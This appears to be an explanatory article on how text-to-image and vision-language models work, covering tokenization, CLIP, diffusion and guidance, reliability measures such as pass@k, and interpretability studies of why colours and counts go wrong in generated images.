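# Text-to-image and other multimodal extensions of language models: how they work, how they fail, and what changes when they control robots

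## What multimodal models are and what reliability means

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, video or robot actions. Many of the best-known ones grew out of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Other multimodal models answer questions about photographs, generate video, or turn a camera image and an instruction into the movements of a robot arm. People now make billions of images a week with these models, so how often the result matches the request matters in practice. It also bears on an older dispute about whether the models understand what they depict.

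### Tokens, embeddings and captions

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. These pieces, called tokens, come from a fixed list. Software can also cut images and actions into tokens so that a model can process them. *DALL·E* (2021), OpenAI's announcement of its first text-to-image model, compares tokens to letters, since each English letter is a token from an alphabet of 26. The model's list held 16,384 tokens for text and 8,192 for images. During training, an algorithm goes through a very large body of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write something new, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called autoregressive generation. The pick usually involves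 chance, so the same request can give different results.

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer is a neural network that processes each token using other tokens in the sequence, and it calculates how much weight to give each of them based on the input. In the prompt "a red cube and a blue ball", "red" can therefore affect the computation for "cube" more than the computation for "ball". Attaching each property to the right object is called attribute binding. OpenAI reported in 2021 that DALL·E tended to mix up colours as the number of objects grew.

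Inside the network, each token becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Training tends to give similar coordinates to words that people use in similar ways. Images can have coordinates too, and if they share a space with words, software can measure how well a picture fits a sentence. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) built such a space with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the task was to predict which of 32,768 randomly chosen text snippets had accompanied a given image. Rickard's *Between Images and Text* describes the result as a common space for comparing images and texts. To sort photographs of dogs from photographs of cats, a user writes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and labels each picture with the sentence closer to it.

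The method spread because nobody had to label the 400 million images by hand. Many later image generators adopted a text encoder of this kind to turn prompts into the vectors that guide image generation. But learning to match images with captions did not teach CLIP everything a caption can express. When OpenAI tested it on counting the objects in an image, it did only slightly better than random guessing.

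### Three directions

A text-to-image model takes a text description and produces an image. A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text, for instance to read a chart or describe a street. Researchers also use VLMs to score images made by other models, and a VLM used this way is called a VLM judge. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes an image and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers make one by training a VLM further on examples of movement. The difference in output matters for safety because a user can discard a bad image but can't undo a movement that has knocked over a pan.

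One model may cover more than one direction. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)* lists text and images as both input and output, video as input only, and audio as unsupported. According to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, this image generator builds on Gemini 3 Flash, one of the company's general-purpose models. The menu on Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page also lists a video generator, a generator of interactive worlds and a line of models for robots.

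### From DALL·E to the systems of late 2026

OpenAI presented DALL·E on 5 January 2021 and released CLIP the same month. DALL·E was a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, and treated caption and picture as one sequence of up to 1,280 tokens. Later versions of DALL·E were diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in steps. Psychologists and linguists ran early tests on one of these, DALL-E 2 (2022).

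ChatGPT used to pass image requests to a separate model, DALL-E 3. In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into the chat model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-4o system card* (2025) describes the new generator as autoregressive and "natively embedded within ChatGPT". Over 130 million users made more than 700 million images in about the first week, according to OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, quoted in Business Standard's *'India is now our fastest-growing market', says OpenAI COO on ChatGPT boom* (2025). When OpenAI opened the model to outside developers that April, it charged them by the token. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds ChatGPT image model "GPT-Image-1" to API for developers* reports that a square image 1,024 pixels wide used 272 tokens at low quality and 4,160 at high quality.

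Google followed with Nano Banana in August 2025, Nano Banana Pro in November and Nano Banana 2 in February 2026, according to Google's *Nano Banana 2* (Raisinghani, 2026). The Pro version could put clean, legible text into a picture, which Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) describes as a difficult problem for many years. OpenAI released a new model in December 2025. A larger change in method came in April 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" in which the system reasons about the request and searches the web as part of making the image.

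The newest systems date from November 2026. On 4 November, OpenAI launched Images 2.6, which lets developers choose how much the model plans a scene before drawing it. Google moved its image editor, Google Pics, to Nano Banana 2.1 in mid-November. *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the new model is less likely to make unrequested edits. *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (Google, 2026) also lists a video model for 15-second clips and Genie 4, which generates explorable worlds at 24 frames a second from a text prompt or a reference image.

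In September OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) put use at more than 3 billion images a week. By November OpenAI's own count was about 4 billion a week across ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its interface for outside developers, as both Mediasat and CIOL (2026) report. This count covers more products than the 2025 figure of 700 million, so comparing the two does not give a reliable growth rate. At the November volume, a fault in one image out of a thousand would occur about 4 million times a week.

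Both companies now advertise reliability as well as how good the images look. OpenAI said in its September announcement that Images 2.5 is better at changing only what the user wants changed, but it gave comparisons with earlier versions rather than success rates. CIOL still lists consistency across repeated generations as an open concern about Images 2.6.

### Doing it once and doing it every time

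Reliability here means how often a system does what a user asked, across repeated attempts, rewordings and changed conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and car making to divide reliability into four parts: consistency (whether repeating a task gives the same result), robustness (whether performance holds when conditions change), predictability (whether the system's stated confidence matches its record) and safety (how bad the failures are). It treats all four as separate from capability. For example, it measures consistency on a single task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, so a system that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The researchers tested 15 language models as agents, which carry out tasks through software tools,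 and found that two years of gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They did not test image generators, so the size of that gap does not carry over to them, but the distinction between capability and reliability still applies.

Suppose each image a model makes for a prompt has an independent 20% chance of satisfying it. At least one of ten images will be right with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, but all ten will be right with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The model is therefore nearly dependable for an advertiser who picks the best of ten, but useless for a program that uses every image unchecked.

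| Chance that one image satisfies the prompt | At least one of ten does | All ten do |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | about 1 in 10 million |
| 50% | 99.9% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 35% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 90% |

The 50% row has some bearing on understanding. A model that always draws a cube and a ball, one red and one blue, but assigns the colours at random will get "a red cube and a blue ball" right about half the time, so one correct picture is poor evidence of attribute binding. Ten correct pictures out of ten are much better evidence, since random colouring would produce them only about once in a thousand tries.

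Showing only selected samples can hide a low success rate. OpenAI disclosed that its 2021 DALL·E announcement showed the best 32 of 512 samples for each caption, as ranked by CLIP. With perfect ranking, a model that got only one image in sixteen right could have filled all 32 places with correct images. OpenAI also reported that rewording a caption without changing its meaning often left DALL·E with no correct images, which is a failure of robustness.

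Researchers write pass@k for success in at least one of k attempts and pass^k for success in all of them. Neither can be calculated from an average over many tasks. A benchmark score of 20% might mean that every prompt succeeds a fifth of the time, as in the example above. It might also mean that a fifth of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do, in which case pass@10 and pass^10 are both 20%. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of language-model agents on analytical work, found something close to the second pattern. It ran each task three times, and on one group of tasks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the same score for "at least once" as for "all three times", so asking again would not have helped. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test on medical records, also counts how often all attempts return the same verdict, right or wrong, because a system that repeats an error can look consistent.

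With image generators, researchers repeat a prompt using different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random part of the process. *WISE* (2025), a benchmark of the world knowledge in generated images, used five seeds and found that its rankings of models barely changed. The rankings are therefore trustworthy, but they reveal little about what one user will get from one prompt, because averaging over many prompts cancels out the variation. *TIQA* (2026) looked at single prompts, also with five seeds, and scored the quality of the text inside the images. Seedream 4.5 and Z-Image-Turbo often had high average scores that varied widely between seeds, so a single image could still come out badly. The older SDXL had lower average scores but varied less.

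The same arithmetic applies within one picture. A compositional prompt is one whose meaning depends on how its parts combine, through counts, relations, negations or attributes tied to particular objects, and the image has to match every part. *EPIC* (2026), a method for guiding image generators on such prompts, satisfied 89.6% of the individual requirements in a 240-prompt test but only 69.4% of the whole prompts. A rival method scored less than three points lower on individual requirements but 15 points lower on whole prompts.

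### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about the reliability of these models comes from several kinds of study. By altering a model's internal values, researchers can show where a colour or a number gets lost. They can do this only with models whose parameters they can inspect, and they learn little about how often users encounter the fault. In other experiments, people judge directly whether a picture shows what the prompt described, but these experiments cover few prompts and don't explain why the model produced the picture.

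Automated benchmarks can compare dozens of models on thousands of images, but their quality depends on their graders and choice of prompts. A score can also rise without a wider improvement. When OpenAI fitted a classifier on top of CLIP to the training images of ImageNet, a standard photo collection, accuracy on ImageNet's test rose by almost 10%, but there was no average gain on seven other datasets that measure robustness. Tests of image reading and physical prediction have correct answers to check against, but a model may reach those answers through familiar patterns, and answering correctly doesn't show that it can draw or move well.

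Records of deployed systems, such as audits, incident reports and the system cards collected on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, show what goes wrong outside the laboratory. They seldom include the number of successful attempts, and developers decide what to disclose in their system cards. Robot trials show whether a machine completed a physical task, and researchers can add perturbations, which are controlled changes such as a moved camera or a reworded instruction. Each trial takes time and equipment, so researchers usually run few of them, and a small sample can overstate reliability. For example, a robot that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 6% chance of succeeding in all of ten trials.

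## How text becomes images and images become tokens

A text-to-image model turns a prompt of perhaps ten words into hundreds of thousands of colour values, in one of two main ways. A transformer can generate the image one token at a time, much as a language model generates a sentence, or a diffusion model can start from random noise and remove it in steps. Both usually work on a compressed version of the image, and neither can recover details lost in compressing the image or encoding the prompt.

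### Writing a picture token by token

A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, because each pixel needs a value for red, green and blue. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, the paper behind the first DALL·E, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) trained two networks instead of feeding pixels straight into a transformer. They argued that raw pixels would take too much memory at high resolution, and that the model would use much of its capacity to learn relations between neighbouring pixels instead of the larger shapes that let people recognise objects.

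One network compresses pictures. Its encoder turns an image into a 32 × 32 grid of 1,024 tokens, roughly one for each block of 8 × 8 pixels. Each token comes from the list of 8,192 image tokens, known as a codebook. The decoder rebuilds the picture from the tokens. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder so that the rebuilt picture resembles the original.

Choosing one of 8,192 entries takes 13 bits, since 2¹³ = 8,192, so the whole grid takes 13,312 bits, or about 1.7 kilobytes. At one byte per colour value, the original image takes about 197 kilobytes, or 118 times as much. The paper gives a factor of 192 because it compares the lengths of the two sequences, not their sizes in bytes. In the examples that Ramesh and colleagues published, the main features stayed recognisable after decoding, but the texture of a cat's fur, the writing on a shopfront and the thin lines of an illustration were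 sometimes lost or distorted. If the decoder can't rebuild small lettering from the tokens of a real photograph, the other network can't reliably produce it, whichever tokens it chooses.

The other network is the transformer. It trained on 250 million pairs of images and captions from the internet, each laid out as one sequence of up to 256 text tokens followed by the 1,024 image tokens. The model splits the probability of a picture into one factor per token:

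P(image | caption) = P(t₁ | caption) × P(t₂ | caption, t₁) × … × P(t₁₀₂₄ | caption, t₁, …, t₁₀₂₃)

Training raises this product for real pairs. The model also learned to predict the caption's tokens, but the researchers gave that part only an eighth of the weight. To draw an image, the system reads the user's prompt, picks 1,024 image tokens in order and passes them to the decoder. The transformer never changes a token it has picked, so if the top of a cube comes out blue, the remaining tokens have to fit with that.

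DALL·E picks each token partly at random, so its pictures vary. In the paper's human evaluation, as in OpenAI's announcement, CLIP ranked 512 candidates, so the results reflect both models working together. Five judges compared DALL·E's pictures with those of an earlier generator, DF-GAN. The majority found DALL·E's more realistic 90.0% of the time and a better match for the caption 93.3% of the time.

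Writing token by token is also slow. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, gives an example of a single image taking 30 seconds on one graphics processor. Doubling a picture's width and height quadruples the number of tokens, so at DALL·E's rate, a picture 1,024 pixels wide would need 16,384. One way around this is to generate a small picture and enlarge it. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes Parti, a Google model that, like DALL·E, writes 1,024 tokens for a 256-pixel picture. A separate network then enlarges the picture to as much as 1,024 pixels. It doesn't receive the prompt, so it has to guess the added detail from the small picture alone.

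### Removing noise

Diffusion models were a known idea before 2020, but Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, were the first, as far as they knew, to get high-quality images out of them. Training starts by spoiling real pictures. A program adds a small amount of random noise to an image, then a little more, for 1,000 steps, until almost nothing of the image remains. It doesn't have to run through all the steps, because one equation gives the noisy picture at any step t:

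xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the original picture, with colour values rescaled to between −1 and 1, ε is random noise drawn from a bell curve, and aₜ is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. At a step where aₜ = 0.64, a colour value of 0.5 and a random draw of −1 give a noisy value of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2.

A neural network then receives the noisy picture and the step number, and its task is to predict the noise. The training loss is the average squared error of this prediction:

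L = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

where ε̂ is the network's prediction. A network that predicts the noise also gives an estimate of the original. In the example, a prediction of −1 gives back (−0.2 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. A prediction of −0.9 gives 0.425, which is slightly too dark.

The network can't go from pure noise to a finished picture in one step. The table shows why, based on the noise schedule that Ho and colleagues used.

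| Step | Weight of the picture | Weight of the noise | Effect of a 0.01 error in the predicted noise on the estimated original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.003 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.00 | 1.6 |

At step 1,000, a tiny error in the prediction moves the estimate across most of the range from −1 to 1. So the sampler, the program that runs the process backwards, takes only a short step each time and then asks the network again:

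xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − bₜ / √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √(1 − bₜ) + σₜ · z

The number bₜ is the share of noise that step t added during training, between 0.0001 and 0.02, and aₜ is the product of (1 − b) over all steps up to t. The last term adds back a small amount of fresh noise, z, scaled by σₜ. The random seed fixes the starting noise and every later addition. Large shapes tend to settle early and fine texture late. A diffusion model revises the whole picture at every step, unlike a transformer that writes tokens one at a time.

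The training loss derived from diffusion theory had a different weight for each noise level. Ho and colleagues dropped these weights, which shifted training from faintly noisy images toward heavily noisy ones, where the network has to work out shapes and not just remove grain. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of very small photographs, this improved the FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) from 13.51 to 3.17. FID measures how closely the statistics of generated images resemble those of real ones, and lower is better. It doesn't measure whether an image matches a prompt, and this early model didn't take prompts.

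### Working on a compressed picture

Running a large network hundreds of times over every pixel takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reported that training the strongest diffusion models of the time took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on one graphics processor. Producing 50,000 samples took about five days on one newer processor, or nearly nine seconds per image. They noted that most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people can't perceive, so they compressed the image first and ran the diffusion process on the compressed version, called the latent. A decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

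This resembles DALL·E's first network, but the latent can hold any numerical values, while DALL·E's tokens had to come from a list of 8,192. Rombach and colleagues could also compress less, because their network kept the picture's two-dimensional layout and could handle larger grids, whereas a transformer needs short sequences. Their reconstructions therefore preserved more detail, though compression still limits small lettering and distant faces. One trained compressor can also serve many different generators. Stable Diffusion used this design, as did its larger successor, described in *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023). The successor has a second text encoder and a denoising network three times the size of the earlier ones.

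Many recent systems use rectified flow, which replaces the winding path from noise to picture with a straighter one. During training, the program mixes picture and noise along a straight line, x = (1 − s) · x₀ + s · ε, where x₀ is the picture, ε is the noise and s runs from 0 to 1. The network learns the velocity, which is how fast and in which direction each value should move to get from noise to picture. For a colour value of 0.5 and a noise value of −1, the velocity is 1.5, and four steps of 0.375 lead from −1 to 0.5. One step would be enough if the path were perfectly straight, but it bends because the same noise could lead to many different pictures, and at the start of the path the network can predict only an average direction. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) write in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* that the straighter path can reduce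 the number of steps needed for a given quality.

### How the prompt steers the picture

So that the prompt can guide the image, the denoising network also takes the text encoder's vectors as input. Its prediction becomes ε̂(xₜ, t, c), where c is the encoded prompt, and the training loss stays the same. The network learns to use the prompt because a caption helps it infer the image beneath the noise. For example, a grey smudge is more likely to be a cat if the caption is "a cat on a sofa".

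When the text encoder comes from CLIP, CLIP's training determines what information it keeps. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) first tried to predict the exact words of each caption. This was slow because people describe similar pictures very differently. A transformer trained this way learned to recognise objects three times more slowly than a simple model that predicted which words were in the caption but ignored their order. Training the simple model to match images with captions instead of predicting words made it another four times more efficient.

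Matching works on batches of N images with their N captions. An image encoder and a text encoder turn each of them into a vector of length 1, and the program calculates the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, which gives an N × N table. The N true pairs lie on the diagonal. For image i, the loss is

−log [ exp(k · sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(k · sᵢⱼ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity of image i and caption j. CLIP adds the same loss for each caption against all the images and averages the two. The multiplier k controls how much a small difference counts, and training sets it along with the other parameters. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with one rival. With k at its starting value of about 14, the model gives the true caption a probability of 67%. At the maximum of 100 that Radford and colleagues allowed, the probability is 99%.

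With batches of 32,768 pairs, the table has over a billion cells. This rigorously tests whether an encoder recognizes the objects and scenes in a picture, but is less effective at testing whether it captures how they fit together. A random batch will rarely contain both "a red cube and a blue ball" and "a blue cube and a red ball", so an encoder that treats the two alike is barely penalized.

The vectors from the text encoder reach the image through cross-attention. Rombach and colleagues used the standard transformer formula:

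Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Each position in the picture supplies a query, a row of Q. Each token of the prompt supplies a key and a value, rows of K and V, and d is the length of the queries and keys. The program compares the query with every key, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds the weighted mix of values to that part of the picture. If one position scores 2 for "cube" and 0 for "ball", the weights are 88% and 12%. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024), a survey of image generators, describes the result as a soft alignment between parts of the prompt and regions of the picture. Because the alignment is soft, the cube's region still receives 12% of the value for "ball", so colours can leak from one object to another.

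### Guidance

Even with cross-attention, early models often followed prompts only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, designed to do without the separate image classifier that an earlier method needed. During training, the program deletes the prompt from a random share of the examples, such as 10%, so one network learns to remove noise both with and without a prompt. When drawing, the sampler runs the network both ways at each step and exaggerates the difference:

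e = e_uncond + w · (e_cond − e_uncond)

Suppose that for one value the network predicts noise of 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. A guidance weight w of 1 gives 0.5, the ordinary prediction. A weight of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45, well beyond anything that the network predicted in either case. (Ho and Salimans write the formula so that their weight is one less, and this setting would be 6.5 in their notation.)

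Guidance favours images from which a classifier could easily recover the prompt. Ho and Salimans illustrated the earlier classifier-based version with three overlapping clouds of points, one per category. As guidance grew stronger, the clouds moved apart and each one shrank. Guidance affects images similarly, and a textbook chapter in *Generative Models* (2026) describes this as trading diversity for better alignment with the prompt. This can help a user who wants consistent results, but someone who asks for ten ideas will get ten similar images.

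A high guidance weight also damages the image. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, traced the garish colours of strongly guided pictures to estimated pixel values outside the range from −1 to 1. Such values never occurred in training, and each sampling step passes them on to the next. Clipping them to that range prevented blank images but left the colours too saturated. Their solution, dynamic thresholding, also rescales the picture. If a chosen high percentile of the values is 1.5, the sampler clips everything to between −1.5 and 1.5 and divides by 1.5, so 1.2 becomes 0.8.

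Token-based models can also use guidance. Yu and colleagues applied the formula to the scores from which Parti picks each token, and reported that images matched difficult prompts significantly better. The formula enlarges the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt, so it can't add information which that difference lacks. If the text encoder's output doesn't preserve which object is red, a larger w can't restore it.

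### What image generators took from language models

An image generator can only follow what its text encoder passes on, so one obvious step was to use a better encoder. Saharia and colleagues gave their model, Imagen, the encoder of T5-XXL, a large language model trained only on text. They froze the encoder, meaning that its parameters stayed fixed while the image model trained. Enlarging the text encoder improved both image quality and prompt alignment much more than enlarging the image model did. On everyday captions, T5-XXL and CLIP's encoder performed about equally well. On DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts created by the same team, with counts, colours and spatial relations, human judges preferred the pictures made with T5-XXL. Imagen also generated a small image and then enlarged it, from 64 pixels to 256 and then to 1,024, but its enlarging networks did receive the prompt.

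Parti's results complicate this. Yu and colleagues also tried starting with a text encoder trained on language, but it helped only marginally. They kept training the encoder on images rather than freezing it, and it then did worse on a standard language test. The continued training may have overwritten what the encoder had learned, but neither team ran an experiment that would confirm or rule this out.

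Parti borrowed another practice from language modelling by keeping the method the same and making the model bigger. Its four versions ran from 350 million to 20 billion parameters, and image quality and prompt alignment improved consistently with size. The largest reached an FID of 7.23 on a standard set of captioned photographs, against 7.27 for Imagen and 17.89 for the first DALL·E. Parti and Imagen thus scored almost the same in 2022 with quite different methods. The comparison slightly favours Parti because, by default, it made 16 pictures per prompt and kept the one that another model ranked best, while Saharia and colleagues reported Imagen's results on random samples without selection.

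#### Machine-written captions

Size doesn't help much when the training captions contain little detail. People who post pictures online rarely describe what the pictures show. *Paper Summary #12* (2024), a blog post on the DALL-E 3 paper, notes that such captions leave out details such as the sink in a kitchen, the position and number of objects, their colours and sizes, and any text in the image. If a photograph of three green apples has the caption "breakfast at last", the pair doesn't train a network to connect words for number or colour with what is in the image.

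Betker, Goh and colleagues, in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, suspected that this was why image generators ignored words in prompts or mixed up their meaning. They trained a captioning model to write detailed descriptions and used it to relabel OpenAI's training images. According to The Decoder, they then compared three image models, one trained on human captions, one on short machine-written captions and one on detailed machine-written captions. They concluded that detailed captions substantially improved how well the models followed prompts. They trained DALL-E 3 on a mixture of about 95% machine-written captions and 5% original ones. Parti had earlier used machine-written captions for part of its data.

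Relabelling has side effects. A five-word prompt is unlike the long descriptions the generator was trained on, so many systems use a language model to expand the prompt before generating the image. The generator also learns from the captioning model's mistakes. If the captioning model labels pictures of five apples as "four apples", the generator will learn an imprecise meaning of "four".

#### One model for text and images

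A separate text encoder passes its vectors in only one direction, while unified models use one network for both text and images. Transfusion, a method that researchers at Meta and elsewhere published in 2024, trains a single transformer with both a next-token prediction loss for text and a noise prediction loss for pieces of images. Text and images can follow each other in one sequence, and the network can use what it learns from text when it generates images. A more recent example is Hunyuan Image 3.0, which Abdoli and colleagues describe as one large autoregressive model for both understanding and generating images. It is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the model's parameters for each token.

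GPT-4o's image generator also belongs to this group. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) presents its main benefit as the ability to draw on everything GPT-4o knows. That would help with a prompt such as "the chemical apparatus for distilling water", where the model has to know what belongs in the picture. Access to this knowledge doesn't necessarily make a unified model better at counting objects or placing them accurately.

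FLUX.2, which the German company Black Forest Labs released in November 2025, still uses two networks, but the one that reads the prompt is much stronger. According to The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 2 with a new multi-reference feature*, a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model from the French company Mistral interprets the prompt and up to ten reference images. A rectified-flow transformer then produces the picture in compressed form. The Decoder tested FLUX.2 with a long prompt, partly in capitals, for a horse riding an astronaut. It found the result surprisingly good, but published only the better of two attempts.

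Comparing finished products doesn't show which design is better. On the 48 hard prompts that Abdoli and colleagues used, FLUX.2 scored 82.3 out of 100 and Hunyuan Image 3.0 scored 63.3, but the two also differ in training data, size and much else. The researchers argue that counting stays hard for all current designs because none explicitly represents a requirement like "exactly four objects".

### Reasoning before drawing

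Language models answer hard questions better when they first write out intermediate steps, and the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 applies the same method to images. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, the system plans the composition and spatial relations before it draws, generates up to eight matching images from one prompt and checks its output. Only paying subscribers got the thinking mode, while the instant mode was available to all users.

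Planning can help in two ways. A language model can make inferences that a prompt requires, such as turning "a clock showing the time two hours after noon" into "a clock showing two o'clock". It can also spell out what the user left implicit, for example that three people at a round table should sit at equal distances. But the part that makes the image still has to carry out the plan, with any weaknesses it has in counting and placement.

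A system that checks its own picture and tries again turns several attempts into one answer. If the checker never errs, the user gets the benefit of picking the best of several images without looking at them. If it accepts wrong pictures, the gain shrinks quickly. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of being right, and the checker accepts every right picture but also a quarter of the wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 20% chance of producing a right picture and a 20% chance of producing a wrong one that the checker accepts, so half of the pictures that users receive are wrong, however often the system retries. OpenAI hasn't published the error rate of its checks. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) compares how often the two modes produced images that break OpenAI's rules, but not how often their images matched the prompt.

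OpenAI has also kept the design of Images 2.0 to itself. The Next Web reports that the company called it a "generalist model" and declined to say whether it uses diffusion, autoregressive generation or a combination. The system card doesn't describe the architecture either. The price of $30 per million output tokens doesn't settle the question, since a company can bill by the token whatever happens inside the model. Because OpenAI hasn't published the design, nobody outside the company can say how the written plan reaches the part that draws. When Images 2.0 puts the wrong number of candles on a cake, an outside researcher can't tell whether the plan had the wrong number, the prompt encoding lost the right one or the generator failed to follow it. Researchers can inspect FLUX.2 directly, because its developer released a 32-billion-parameter version that anyone can download.

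### From pictures to words

In the most common design for a vision-language model, software cuts an image into square patches, an image encoder turns each patch into a vector, and a small network called a projector converts these vectors to the length of the language model's word embeddings. The language model then receives one sequence in which some positions hold pieces of the image and others hold words, and processes them all with the same attention. Unlike DALL·E, vision-language models don't usually translate the image into entries from a fixed list.

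ViT-L/14, one of CLIP's image encoders, is a large vision transformer that uses patches 14 pixels wide. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches, each with 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. The encoder's attention layers combine information across patches, so the vector for a patch of brown fur can also reflect that it belongs to a dog. Radford and colleagues reduced the whole picture to one vector to match it with captions. A vision-language model normally keeps the separate patch vectors, because a question may concern one corner of the image. The simplest projector multiplies each patch vector h by a matrix of learned numbers W, giving v = W · h, and v takes the place of a word embedding.

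Training uses captions or questions with answers, and the loss is the familiar one for text:

L = −Σᵢ log P(wordᵢ | image, word₁, …, wordᵢ₋₁)

*Paper Summary #12* describes the captioning model behind DALL-E 3 as a language model that predicts each token from the image and the tokens it has already written. A weakness of this approach is that the earlier words are sometimes enough to predict the next one without the image. After "a bowl of fruit with apples and", for example, "bananas" is a good guess whatever the bowl contains.

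An image can lose detail before it reaches the language model. Shrinking a scanned page from 1,120 pixels to 224 reduces a letter 15 pixels tall to 3 pixels, inside a 14-pixel patch. Many systems therefore cut large pictures into tiles and encode each tile separately. Cutting this page into 5 × 5 tiles keeps its full resolution but takes 25 × 256 = 6,400 positions in the sequence instead of 256, with a matching rise in computation. Developers choose a compromise between detail and computation, and users seldom know which one applies to the picture they upload.

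A VLM judge and a robot model process input images in the same way, although the robot model outputs action tokens as well as words. If the encoder drops the difference between four candles and five, the judge cannot count them reliably. If it drops the edge of a glass, no later step in the robot model can recover that edge from the same frame.

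## Evidence from inside the models on why details go wrong

If a prompt asks for a red cube and the picture shows a blue one, the error could come from the training captions, the text encoder, the attention between words and picture, or what the denoising network has learned about how things usually look. The finished image doesn't show which of these caused the error, so researchers change one internal value, generate the image again from the same random seed, and check whether the error appears or disappears.

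*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) examines how FLUX.1 schnell handles colours, counts, positions and negations. FLUX.1 schnell, a 2024 model from Black Forest Labs, draws a picture in four denoising steps. The researchers trained simplified stand-ins for parts of the network. These stand-ins break the network's computation into "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as red areas of the picture or the word "left". The researchers then strengthened or weakened a feature during generation, and annotators labelled the resulting images without knowing what had changed.

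### Colours on the wrong object

The prompt "a red cube and a blue ball" shows how cross-attention can mix up colours. Suppose that at one position where the cube is forming, the query scores 3 for "cube", 2 for "red", 1 for "blue" and 0 for "ball". Ignoring "a" and "and", the attention weights are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, so "red" gets almost three times the weight of "blue". "Red" can get more weight only if its vector contains some information about the cube, or if the region has already started to turn red. Otherwise, "red" and "blue" might both score 2. Each then gets 21%, and the colour of the cube depends on the random noise.

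The text encoder has to supply that trace, largely from word order. *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2022) concluded that models such as CLIP treat captions nearly as unordered collections of words. *Text Encoders Bottleneck Compositionality in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Kamath et al., 2023) traced much of the loss to the text encoder. Both papers studied captions compressed into one vector, whereas cross-attention receives a vector for every token, which can preserve more of the caption's structure.

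Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, tested what happens when word order is missing. They trained small image generators from scratch on pictures of two shapes, one red and one blue, with captions such as "red square above blue circle". Without word order, the model drew the right shapes in 86% of images and the right colours in 90%, but it matched colours to shapes correctly in only 42%, and got both the matching and the positions right in only 21%. Guessing the matching and the positions would give about the same result, since each guess is right half the time. With word order, the last two figures were both about 85%.

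*Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer et al., 2023) tries to correct attention during sampling by adjusting the noisy picture so that each object word receives strong attention somewhere. In the example, one region has to attend strongly to "cube" and another to "ball". This mainly prevents missing objects, but it also helps with colours if the right colour word then goes along with each noun.

The gains from such corrections can be small. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, studied unusual combinations such as a blue pizza in two older models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. On six prompts, changing the attention raised the share of correctly coloured pixels within the object by 2.7 percentage points. Changing the text vectors to resemble those of common combinations lowered that share.

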